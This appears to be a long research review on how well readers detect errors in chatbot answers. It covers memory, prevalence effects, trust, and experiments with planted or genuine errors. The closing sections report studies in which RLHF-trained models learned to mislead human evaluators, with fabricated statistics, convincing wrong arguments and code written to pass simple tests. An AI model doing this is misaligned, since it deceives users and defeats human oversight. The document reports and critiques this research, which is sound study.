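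The readers knew they were drawing on the stories. But reading an answer in a story also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when it was a wrong answer that people rarely gave without reading the story. Someone who picks up a false date from a chatbot may likewise come to think they already knew it, and then have no reason to recheck it.

Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tested ways to keep readers from learning errors in stories. Warning readers that the stories contained errors didn't help, and neither did simplifying the stories, which should have left more attention free for checking. Asking readers to look for errors after every sentence did help, though few people would read a chatbot's answer that way. Even then, readers repeated 5% of the errors they had flagged, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013).

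The effect could be larger or smaller with chatbots. People know that fiction is invented, so they might absorb even more from text presented as fact. But someone who wants a single date may skim the rest of the answer and remember none of it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports that talking to a chatbot increased false memories in simulated witness interviews. The study tested chatbots' effect on memory directly, but for events that people had witnessed, not facts that they had looked up.

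### When errors become rare

Better chatbots make fewer errors, but readers may then pay less attention. If errors fell from 20 to 5 per 100 claims while the share that readers catch fell from 60% to 20%, readers would miss 4 errors per 100 claims instead of 8. The error rate would fall by three quarters, but the number of missed errors would only halve. A smaller improvement could leave readers worse off. If errors fell only to 10 per 100 claims and readers caught 10% of them, they would miss 9.

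These catch rates are invented, but research on visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a picture of a bag, gives reason to expect some decline. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe later had untrained observers search bags for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the threats when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000, according to his account in Scientific American, *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

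Those figures also suggest that the invented example is too pessimistic. In the example, the share of errors missed doubles after only a fourfold drop in errors, whereas in Wolfe's experiment it took a 25-fold drop in threats. Observers in the experiment missed about 10 threats per 100 bags when threats were common and 0.8 when they were rare, so they let far fewer through despite being less alert.

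Extremely rare targets, however, can be very hard to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, which could explain some of the gap.

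*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, not only in novices in laboratories. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

Rare errors likely go unnoticed for more than one reason. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. People also seem to need more evidence before reporting something they rarely see. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed more of the rare cases but raised fewer false alarms. Similarly, a reader who has found a chatbot right 50 times in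 a row may notice something odd and assume their own memory is wrong.

Readers are likely to miss more errors than people doing a visual search, at any error rate, because a wrong year looks just like a right one, whereas someone searching a bag for a knife knows what a knife looks like. The prevalence effect may hardly matter for obscure claims, since a reader who can't recognize an error will miss it however closely they read. It should matter most for familiar claims and for whether readers decide to look something up.

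A direct test would vary the share of false claims in chatbot answers and count how many errors readers catch. Anthis and colleagues varied the error rate but measured trust through bids. People who had seen one, three or five failures in ten attempts bid an average of $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 for a chance at a $0.50 reward. If they expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, that chance was worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Their bids therefore fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. They also saw every failure, whereas a chatbot's user may never learn about an error. In *EduPanel*, which did count the errors caught, experts found 44% of the planted errors. But about a quarter of the scores they reviewed were wrong, so they had much more reason to stay alert than most chatbot users do.

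### Do people presume truth or filter what they hear?

Psychologists disagree about how much people check what they are told. Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, it doesn't occur to them that a statement might be false. Levine considers this sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without trust. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he says that without such trust people would have to assess every piece of information and would get bogged down in uncertainty.

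In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) think that people constantly monitor what they hear, usually without being aware of it. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide only because everyone is watching everyone else. They also ask how people could recognize a reason for suspicion if they weren't already watching for one.

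Much of the dispute is about experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whose work Levine draws on. Gilbert's team showed people statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the researchers distracted people during the "false" signal, people tended to remember the statement as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept a statement first and reject it only afterwards, with extra effort.

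Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. They cite a similar experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) that used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father". Participants in that experiment did not automatically accept the statements.

If, as that reply suggests, people let errors through because nothing is at stake, paying them should remove most of the Moses illusion, but Speckmann and Unkelbach found that it removed only a little. There is also evidence, however, that readers check statements without being prompted. Kubsch cites experiments in which readers slowed down at statements that contradicted their knowledge, even when the task required them to ignore the contradiction. Both sides may be partly right, because readers may register that something is wrong, but too weakly to change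 their answer.

Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares Levine's theory with another account, in which people weigh the information they have by how much they think it reveals. On that account, a reader who knows nothing about a subject would presumably rely on the chatbot's general reputation. That is reasonable on average, but it doesn't help the reader find the one wrong claim in 20.

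Levine's research is about people deceiving people, and Sperber and colleagues, also writing about people, consider dishonesty a bigger danger than honest mistakes. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a museum's opening has no motive that might arouse suspicion. Kubsch makes a related point against Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, who has argued that people are hard to fool. A person who speaks confidently risks their reputation if they are wrong, so their confidence is some evidence of knowledge. A chatbot can sound equally confident without that risk.

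Some evidence suggests that people don't treat AI exactly as they treat one another. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites research in which teenagers and adults were more vigilant toward some AI sources than others, often because of how familiar or neutral the sources seemed. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) suggests that fluent AI text may be making people less ready to believe what they read.

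General doubts about AI are common. In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), only 2% of respondents said that generative AI tools never make mistakes, and 18% said the tools rarely do. But knowing that chatbots make mistakes is different from suspecting a particular statement. In Levine's first deception experiment, published in 1990, even people whom the researchers had made highly suspicious leaned toward believing what they heard.

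*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) is the closest test of a trigger with AI. People supervised an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for them, and some of its work contained defects with no outward sign. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, and fixing a defect takes more than noticing it, but the pattern fits Levine's theory, with suspicion fading after a single good result. Chatbot users would rarely get such a warning, because a wrong date in a paragraph seldom looks like a failure.

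## Experiments on whether readers catch the errors

In several experiments, researchers gave people wrong answers from an AI and recorded how they responded. The researchers planted the errors in some experiments, so they knew exactly which errors there were to find, and used the chatbot's own errors in others.

Few of these experiments observe people noticing a mistake. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) compares 18 studies and distinguishes between suspecting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measure reliance, but far fewer measure suspicion or checking. When an error doesn't appear in someone's finished work, the person may have caught it or may have had no use for that part of the answer.

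### Errors planted in everyday tasks

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, for *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. Participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to state particular falsehoods and defend them if asked about them. They had 15 minutes for each task and did the ranking quiz twice, once with the chatbot and once without.

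| Task | Planted errors | What people could check against |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking, with false reasons | Their own common sense |
| Summarize a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered details | The article |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | The web |

In the quiz, people's rankings were significantly further from the experts' when they had the chatbot's help. The planted rankings were meant to be plausible, but they were very bad. The moon ranking put a box of matches third, although there is no air to burn them in, and water 13th. The experts put matches last and water second. On average, items in the moon ranking were 5.1 places away from their positions in the experts' list, about the same as if they had been shuffled at random (5.0). The desert ranking put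 two litres of strong liquor first and was off by 6.7 places on average, which is worse than shuffling.

For the other two tasks, Liu and colleagues counted how many of the planted errors appeared in each person's summary or itinerary. They show the results as histograms and give no average, so the study doesn't provide a catch rate to compare with other experiments. The count is also an imperfect measure of whether people noticed the errors, because a summary leaves out most of an article's details, and people may have omitted some of the 11 errors just for lack of space.

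Liu and colleagues logged every click, scroll and paste, then looked for sequences that went with high or low overreliance. In the trip task, people with high overreliance typically pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit it. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. Some people started the summary or the trip plan by reading through the task page on their own, which never happened in the groups with high overreliance. In the quiz, people with low overreliance tended to read the chatbot's answer and then rank the items themselves, while those with high overreliance went back to it for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds.

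Another pattern suggests that doubt isn't enough to catch an error. Nine people in the quiz, all in a group with high overreliance, paused and then typed follow-up questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot, "and it convinced me".

All of these results are correlations, and some are based on very few people. Someone in a hurry may both paste more and check less. If that explains the link, persuading people to paste less wouldn't help them catch more errors.

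### Doctors given flawed suggestions

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, conventional references, both or neither. Half got unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

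Physicians with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those with flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, and their first choice was right in 76.1% of cases. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for first-choice diagnosis.

These averages understate the effect of a flawed suggestion because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians given flawed suggestions must have been right in about 62% of the flawed cases, or 54% using the adjusted difference. Flawed suggestions therefore prevented a correct diagnosis roughly three or four times in ten. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the rate was presumably higher among those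 who read the flawed suggestions.

Some of that loss comes from lacking good advice rather than believing bad advice. The comparison group had correct suggestions to use, while a physician who recognized a flawed suggestion still had to solve the case without that help. The trial had no third group working without AI, so it couldn't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

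### Errors that chatbots made on their own

The largest of these experiments used no planted errors. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

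When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of their answers, and the control group did significantly better. Part of the problem was that some people left necessary information out of their first message, which happened in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely.

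The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the list that a separate panel of doctors had drawn up. People's final answers named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on the list. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have given 34%, so people were barely better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

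The same averages give a rough idea of how many suggestions people kept in their final answers. Each conversation contained about 1.5 wrong suggestions, and each final answer about 0.8 wrong conditions, so people kept at most 56% of the wrong suggestions, compared with at most 69% of the right ones. Both true figures are probably lower, because some of the conditions people listed would have been their own ideas.

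The 56% isn't a reliable measure of how often people missed errors. The question asked for *all* the conditions people considered relevant, which gave them little reason to drop a doubtful one. A condition missing from the doctors' list may also have been a sensible possibility rather than a false statement, since a diagnosis is harder to settle than a date.

Some answers in the conversations were plainly wrong, though, and some of these errors were easier for a reader to spot than others. One chatbot recommended calling part of a US phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line. A person in Britain can see that neither is any use. In another case, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room, which doesn't look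 wrong to a reader without medical knowledge.

People also judged the replies differently. One person explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another appears to have held back a detail to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

### An early study of programmers

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. The study dates from ChatGPT's first year, so its error rates are out of date. ChatGPT misunderstood the question more often than it got facts wrong. Errors appeared in 45% of answers to the most viewed questions and 58% of answers to the least viewed, which matches the later finding that models do worse on obscure subjects.

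The researchers then had 12 programmers judge ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. The programmers could search the web and run the code, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. All 12 ran code from at least one answer, but they still missed 39% of the wrong answers.

Seven of the 12 programmers said afterwards that ChatGPT's logical, readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one about a third of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained errors. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the exercise (63%) were wrong, so the programmers didn't favor its correct answers over its wrong ones.

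The 39% comes from 12 people rating about five questions each, so it could easily have been much higher or lower. It is still sobering, because these people had the skills and tools to check and had been asked to do so.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examined how such misjudgements happen. Evaluators rated answers from several anonymized models in three rounds. They often failed to separate whether an answer was correct from whether it was relevant or consistent. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible.

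This fits the programmers' own accounts, but the cause is hard to identify because each round changed both the tasks and the rating forms, and evaluators in the later rounds had already done more ratings. Denser tasks, a different form or tiredness could each explain why they became less careful. The study is better evidence of how people misjudge answers than of how often they do it.

### Experts and lay readers

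Experience helps people catch errors, at least with images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

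| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check independently.

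That second finding may explain much of the first, since experts can check more answers from memory. It would also explain why expertise has limits, because a specialist who has never come across a fact can't check it from memory either.

There is less evidence from text. Six of the 12 programmers blamed their mistakes on a lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between knowing a topic and overlooking a wrong answer. With a sample that small, they could have missed a large effect. *EduPanel*, discussed earlier, had no lay group to compare with its experts.

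The figures from these experiments are hard to compare because the tasks had little in common, and none of the experiments gave experts and lay people the same text with the same errors. Programmers caught 61% of wrong answers, physicians got roughly 54% to 62% of the flawed cases right, and lay users dropped at least 44% of the chatbots' wrong suggestions. Those figures give experts only a modest lead, but the lay users also dropped at least 31% of the correct suggestions, so much of their apparent error-catching was indiscriminate. The radiology result is the best evidence that expertise matters, but it compares specialists with other specialists and doesn't show how large the gap between experts and lay people would be for a chatbot's paragraph about history or tax.

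### Would people do better in ordinary use?

People in these experiments may miss errors partly because they have too little time. Liu and colleagues accept that their 15-minute limit may have pushed people to take plausible answers without checking them. The physicians had 12 and a half minutes per case. But time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the programmers didn't have to finish all eight questions and were told to put thoroughness ahead of speed. People are also short of time outside experiments. The physician trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, lists time constraints and fatigue among the conditions that can make doctors on real wards defer to AI.

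Planted errors are open to a different criticism when the chatbot defends them. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people could check an answer only by questioning the chatbot, which the researchers had set up to defend its errors. Some real chatbots would have backed down when asked about air on the moon. Liu and colleagues reply that models often stick to their first answer even when it is wrong, which was certainly true of older models. The criticism is weaker for the trip-plan study, where people could use a search engine, and doesn't apply to the study of programmers, where the wrong answers came from ChatGPT itself.

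Planted errors are also far more common than real ones. Half of the physicians' flawed set contained errors, as did 30% of the later mammograms. Because of the prevalence effect, readers of a chatbot that is right nine times in ten may catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did. Researchers also choose errors that somebody could in principle detect, as with the sneezing article, where the correct version was on the screen. A chatbot's own errors tend to fall on obscure details, where the reader has nothing to compare them with. Both differences suggest that planted-error experiments overstate how well readers catch errors.

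The age of the models weakens some of these results but not others. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and current models would surely offer fewer wrong diagnoses, but that doesn't make people any better at picking out the ones that remain. In a planted-error experiment, the researchers set the number of errors, so a better model changes little except the style of the text. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 physicians with ChatGPT-5.1, using a design much like that of the earlier physician trial and again planting errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw accuracy ratings for the suggestions scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, which suggests that the unaided group was still missing errors.

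The participants had little at stake. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 and acknowledge that a written scenario lacks the urgency and stress of real symptoms. People who are ill might check more carefully. But paying people for correct answers did little to reduce the Moses illusion, and Liu and colleagues suggest that high stakes could make people defer to the AI more, if they use its advice to protect themselves from blame.

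The instructions may matter as much as the stakes. Liu and colleagues told people to complete the tasks with the chatbot and warned them that they might be paid less if they didn't take the work seriously, so some of what the study counts as overreliance may be people following instructions. The programmers' whole task was to judge whether answers were correct, which encouraged them to look for errors. Someone looking up a date at home gets neither instruction and probably has less reason than the programmers to suspect a mistake.

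### Is it the mixing that hides the errors?

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* says that chatbots often gave people a mix of good and bad information, and that people struggled to tell the two apart. This accurately describes the conversations, but Bean and colleagues had no group that received only bad suggestions, so the study doesn't show that people would have spotted the bad information more easily without the good mixed in.

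None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of mixing correct answers with wrong ones. The first physician trial compared errors in three of six cases with errors in none, and would have needed a third group with errors in all six. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, which may well have made them less vigilant, but no group saw wrong suggestions from the start. Blanchard and colleagues list a quiz experiment by Pak and colleagues in which a chatbot mixed wrong answers with correct ones, but that experiment varied politeness. Across the 18 studies, researchers varied features such as source links, warnings, explanations and expressions of uncertainty, but not the amount of correct material around an error.

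A proper test of whether true statements make a nearby error harder to spot would put the same false date into two answers, one otherwise true and one otherwise false, and count how often readers catch that date. Counting how often they reject the whole answer would be misleading. Suppose a reader has a 20% chance of spotting any given error, whatever surrounds it. If an answer has one error among ten claims, the reader will miss it 80% of the time. If all ten claims are wrong, the reader will miss every error only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The mostly true answer would look far more deceptive, but only because it contains fewer errors to find.

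If each error is measured separately, the result could go either way. True statements might make readers trust the false one beside them, as the design of the mammogram experiment assumes, or they might make no difference to a reader who can't judge the date anyway. In the wholly false answer, finding one error could put readers on their guard for the rest, much as people supervising an AI agent fixed more hidden defects right after a visible failure. Readers would then be more likely to miss the false date among true statements, because no other error would have alerted them.

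## Experiments on what makes a wrong answer look right

A reader who can't check a date can still judge it by the text around it. This works fairly well with human writers, because people find it hard to write a clear, detailed paragraph about something they don't know. Someone unsure when Bob Marley's home became a museum would probably leave out the year or write "in the 1980s", but a chatbot can give a wrong year as smoothly as the right one.

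Suppose half of the people who write about a subject know it well, and that 80% of those who know it write polished paragraphs, compared with 20% of those who don't. A reader who sees a polished paragraph should then be 80% sure that its writer knows the subject, up from 50%. But if a system writes polished paragraphs 99% of the time whether or not it has the facts, the reader learns nothing from the polish and should stay at 50%.

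### Good writing and easy reading

Processing fluency is how easy a reader finds a text to take in, which is different from how well the text is written. Text can be easy to take in because it stands out on the screen, because it rhymes, or because the reader has seen it before, so even a clumsy slogan is easy to read the tenth time. A layperson may still read a well-written paragraph about contract law slowly.

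Reber and Schwarz tested ease of reading on its own in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easier to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the easier-to-read statements true more often.

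The effect was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, give it as *d* = 0.13, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a highly visible statement would be rated higher than a less visible one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some later experiments found much larger effects, but Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found none in two new experiments. Their participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours had made reading easier without making the statements seem truer. There is therefore only weak evidence that making a claim easier to see is enough to make it look true.

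The evidence on repetition is much stronger. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate how likely 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics and sport were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The students rated repeated statements as more likely to be true each time, whether or not they were.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with more than 31,000 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated an effect size of 0.37 for repetition, meaning that a repeated statement would be rated as truer than a new one about 60% of the time. The effect was similar for true and false statements, so repetition doesn't help readers tell them apart. Earlier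 studies they cite found the effect even when people knew the relevant facts or had a financial incentive to be accurate.

The effect was 0.47 when people simply read a statement the first time they saw it, but 0.10, not clearly different from zero, when they had to judge whether it was true. Someone who wants one date from a chatbot's answer probably reads the rest without judging whether it is true.

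Silva and colleagues point out that repetition can be a sensible cue to truth in ordinary life. People mostly say things they believe, and a fact has one true version but many false ones, so the true version should come up more often. That reasoning holds only if the repetitions come from separate sources. If a chatbot gives a wrong year in its first sentence and again in a closing summary, the reader has seen it twice but has no more evidence for it. The studies mostly used short, separate statements, so it is unclear how much repetition within one answer affects belief.

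People can also learn to distrust text that is easy to read if they get feedback on their judgements, which chatbot users rarely do. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants judged obviously true or false statements and got feedback, with the false ones always in more visible colours. Afterwards they tended to believe the less visible statements. Silva and colleagues found the tendency to believe repeated statements harder to reverse, though their experiment had only 45 participants.

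### How well readers judge a model's answers

Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied something closer to a chatbot's explanation than colour or repetition. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, they showed 301 US adults 40 questions each, with answers a model had actually given, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple choice, they used the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

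The 122 people in the first experiment read explanations that the models had written without instructions about tone or length. The table gives the AUC, the measure of discrimination described earlier.

| | Readers' estimates | Model's internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance (0.5) at judging whether answers were correct. The models' internal confidence was a much better guide, so the models contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers. People who thought they knew a topic well were not reliably better at judging the answers.

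### Length and certainty

The other 179 participants read explanations that the models wrote in nine styles, combining three levels of confidence (sure, somewhat sure and not sure) with three lengths. The shortest explanations stated only the answer and the level of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and about 9 words.

Readers trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least. They also trusted longer explanations more, but these didn't help them see which answers were right. Discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

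In this experiment, the researchers assigned the styles regardless of how sure the model was, which is probably why both figures are below the 0.59 or so in the first experiment. For example, one question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity" and, as instructed, wrote one paragraph expressing certainty and another containing the words "not completely convinced".

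A confident tone may have the most influence on readers who are least able to check the answer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, people rely on a model most when it expresses high confidence about a topic they are unsure of.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. From their existing data, they kept only the responses in which the two happened to match, such as those where a reader saw "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In that subset, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy.

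Their own choices did not improve, however. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also picked an answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they picked the same one. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The models were right about half the time overall, so people had correctly doubted the weaker answers, but the ones they chose instead were slightly worse. A reader with the same doubt could do better by looking up the answer.

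These models are now old, and the questions were not a typical sample. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. This selection probably exaggerates how much people overrate chatbots. A participant who expected GPT-3.5 to do as well as it did on ordinary questions would have overestimated it here even if they read every explanation correctly. This objection applies less to the discrimination results, because they depend on how readers ranked the answers and not on how high their estimates were overall.

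### Warmth, links and conversation

A friendly tone may also make people more willing to accept an answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil (Colombia). A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each, and about half of the suggestions were wrong. Participants could also search the web.

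Some participants, chosen at random, got a neutral chatbot, and the rest got a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers, but it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further at the end.

Going by the published coefficient, the odds that people agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The evidence is modest, because a difference that large would come up by chance about 3% of the time and Yazan and colleagues tested many other possible influences.

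Warmth also seemed to increase agreement with *correct* answers by almost as much, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance. A warm tone may therefore act much like length, raising trust in right and wrong answers alike. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, perhaps partly because people who rejected a wrong suggestion still had three options left, two of them wrong. The chatbots also differed only mildly in warmth, with participants rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one 5.7.

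Both chatbots gave working links to sources, with wrong answers as well as right ones. Participants hardly ever opened them. Only 1% of the web pages they visited, excluding AI tools, were pages the chatbot had linked to. If the links affected people's trust, it was mostly because people saw them, not because they read the linked pages. The size of that effect is unknown because the experiment had no chatbot without links. A reader who treats an unopened link as support will often be mistaken, because many of Google's AI Overviews had links that didn't fully support them.

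The chat format itself may make information seem more credible. Yazan and colleagues cite Anderl and colleagues (2024), who found that people considered information more credible in a conversation than as static text, such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in it. They also cite a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of these people considered the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

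### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

An explanation can help readers judge a claim when the answer is right and mislead them when it is wrong. Si and colleagues (2024) had people check claims with help from either ChatGPT or Wikipedia passages. According to Yazan and colleagues, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the ChatGPT group was faster. But people who read ChatGPT's explanations did worse on the claims it got wrong.

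Two groups of readers can therefore have the same average accuracy but face very different risks. Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of claims right, and its readers correctly judge 90% of those claims but only 20% of the ones it gets wrong. Overall, the readers are right 76% of the time. People who read passages instead might also be right 76% of the time, without being especially weak on any group of claims. An experiment that reported only the average would find no difference between the two groups, even though the chatbot's readers would miss four out of five of its errors.

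The same example shows why a better chatbot could help readers more on average and still mislead them just as often when it is wrong. If it were right about 95% of claims and nothing else changed, its readers would be right 86.5% of the time, well above the rate for passage readers, but they would still miss 80% of the chatbot's remaining errors.

### Training on human approval

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model would write a confident explanation for an answer even when its internal confidence is low. One is that once the model has written an answer, the words most likely to follow are ones that support it. The other is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

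The usual form of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's replies, a second program called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and further training adjusts the original model to produce replies with high predicted ratings. If raters miss an error, a wrong answer can also get a high score.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model with human feedback makes its wrong answers more persuasive. They had a small model, Llama 2 7B, choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one based on general chatbot ratings and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. Then 35 experienced readers, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

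In a separate experiment, a model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. The model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly run a few simple tests.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted far more of the wrong answers afterwards. The table shows this increase for only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

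| | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the reward model based on ratings of arguments, readers made the wrong decision 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because they used the full three minutes both before and after training.

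The untrained model's errors were often easy to notice, for example when it started an argument for one answer and finished it in favour of the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics that persuaded a reader. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test that the students wrote.

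### A challenge to the training result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received only about the first 480 in training. In a check they ran, GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable from the shortened stories. The reward models weren't given the stories at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

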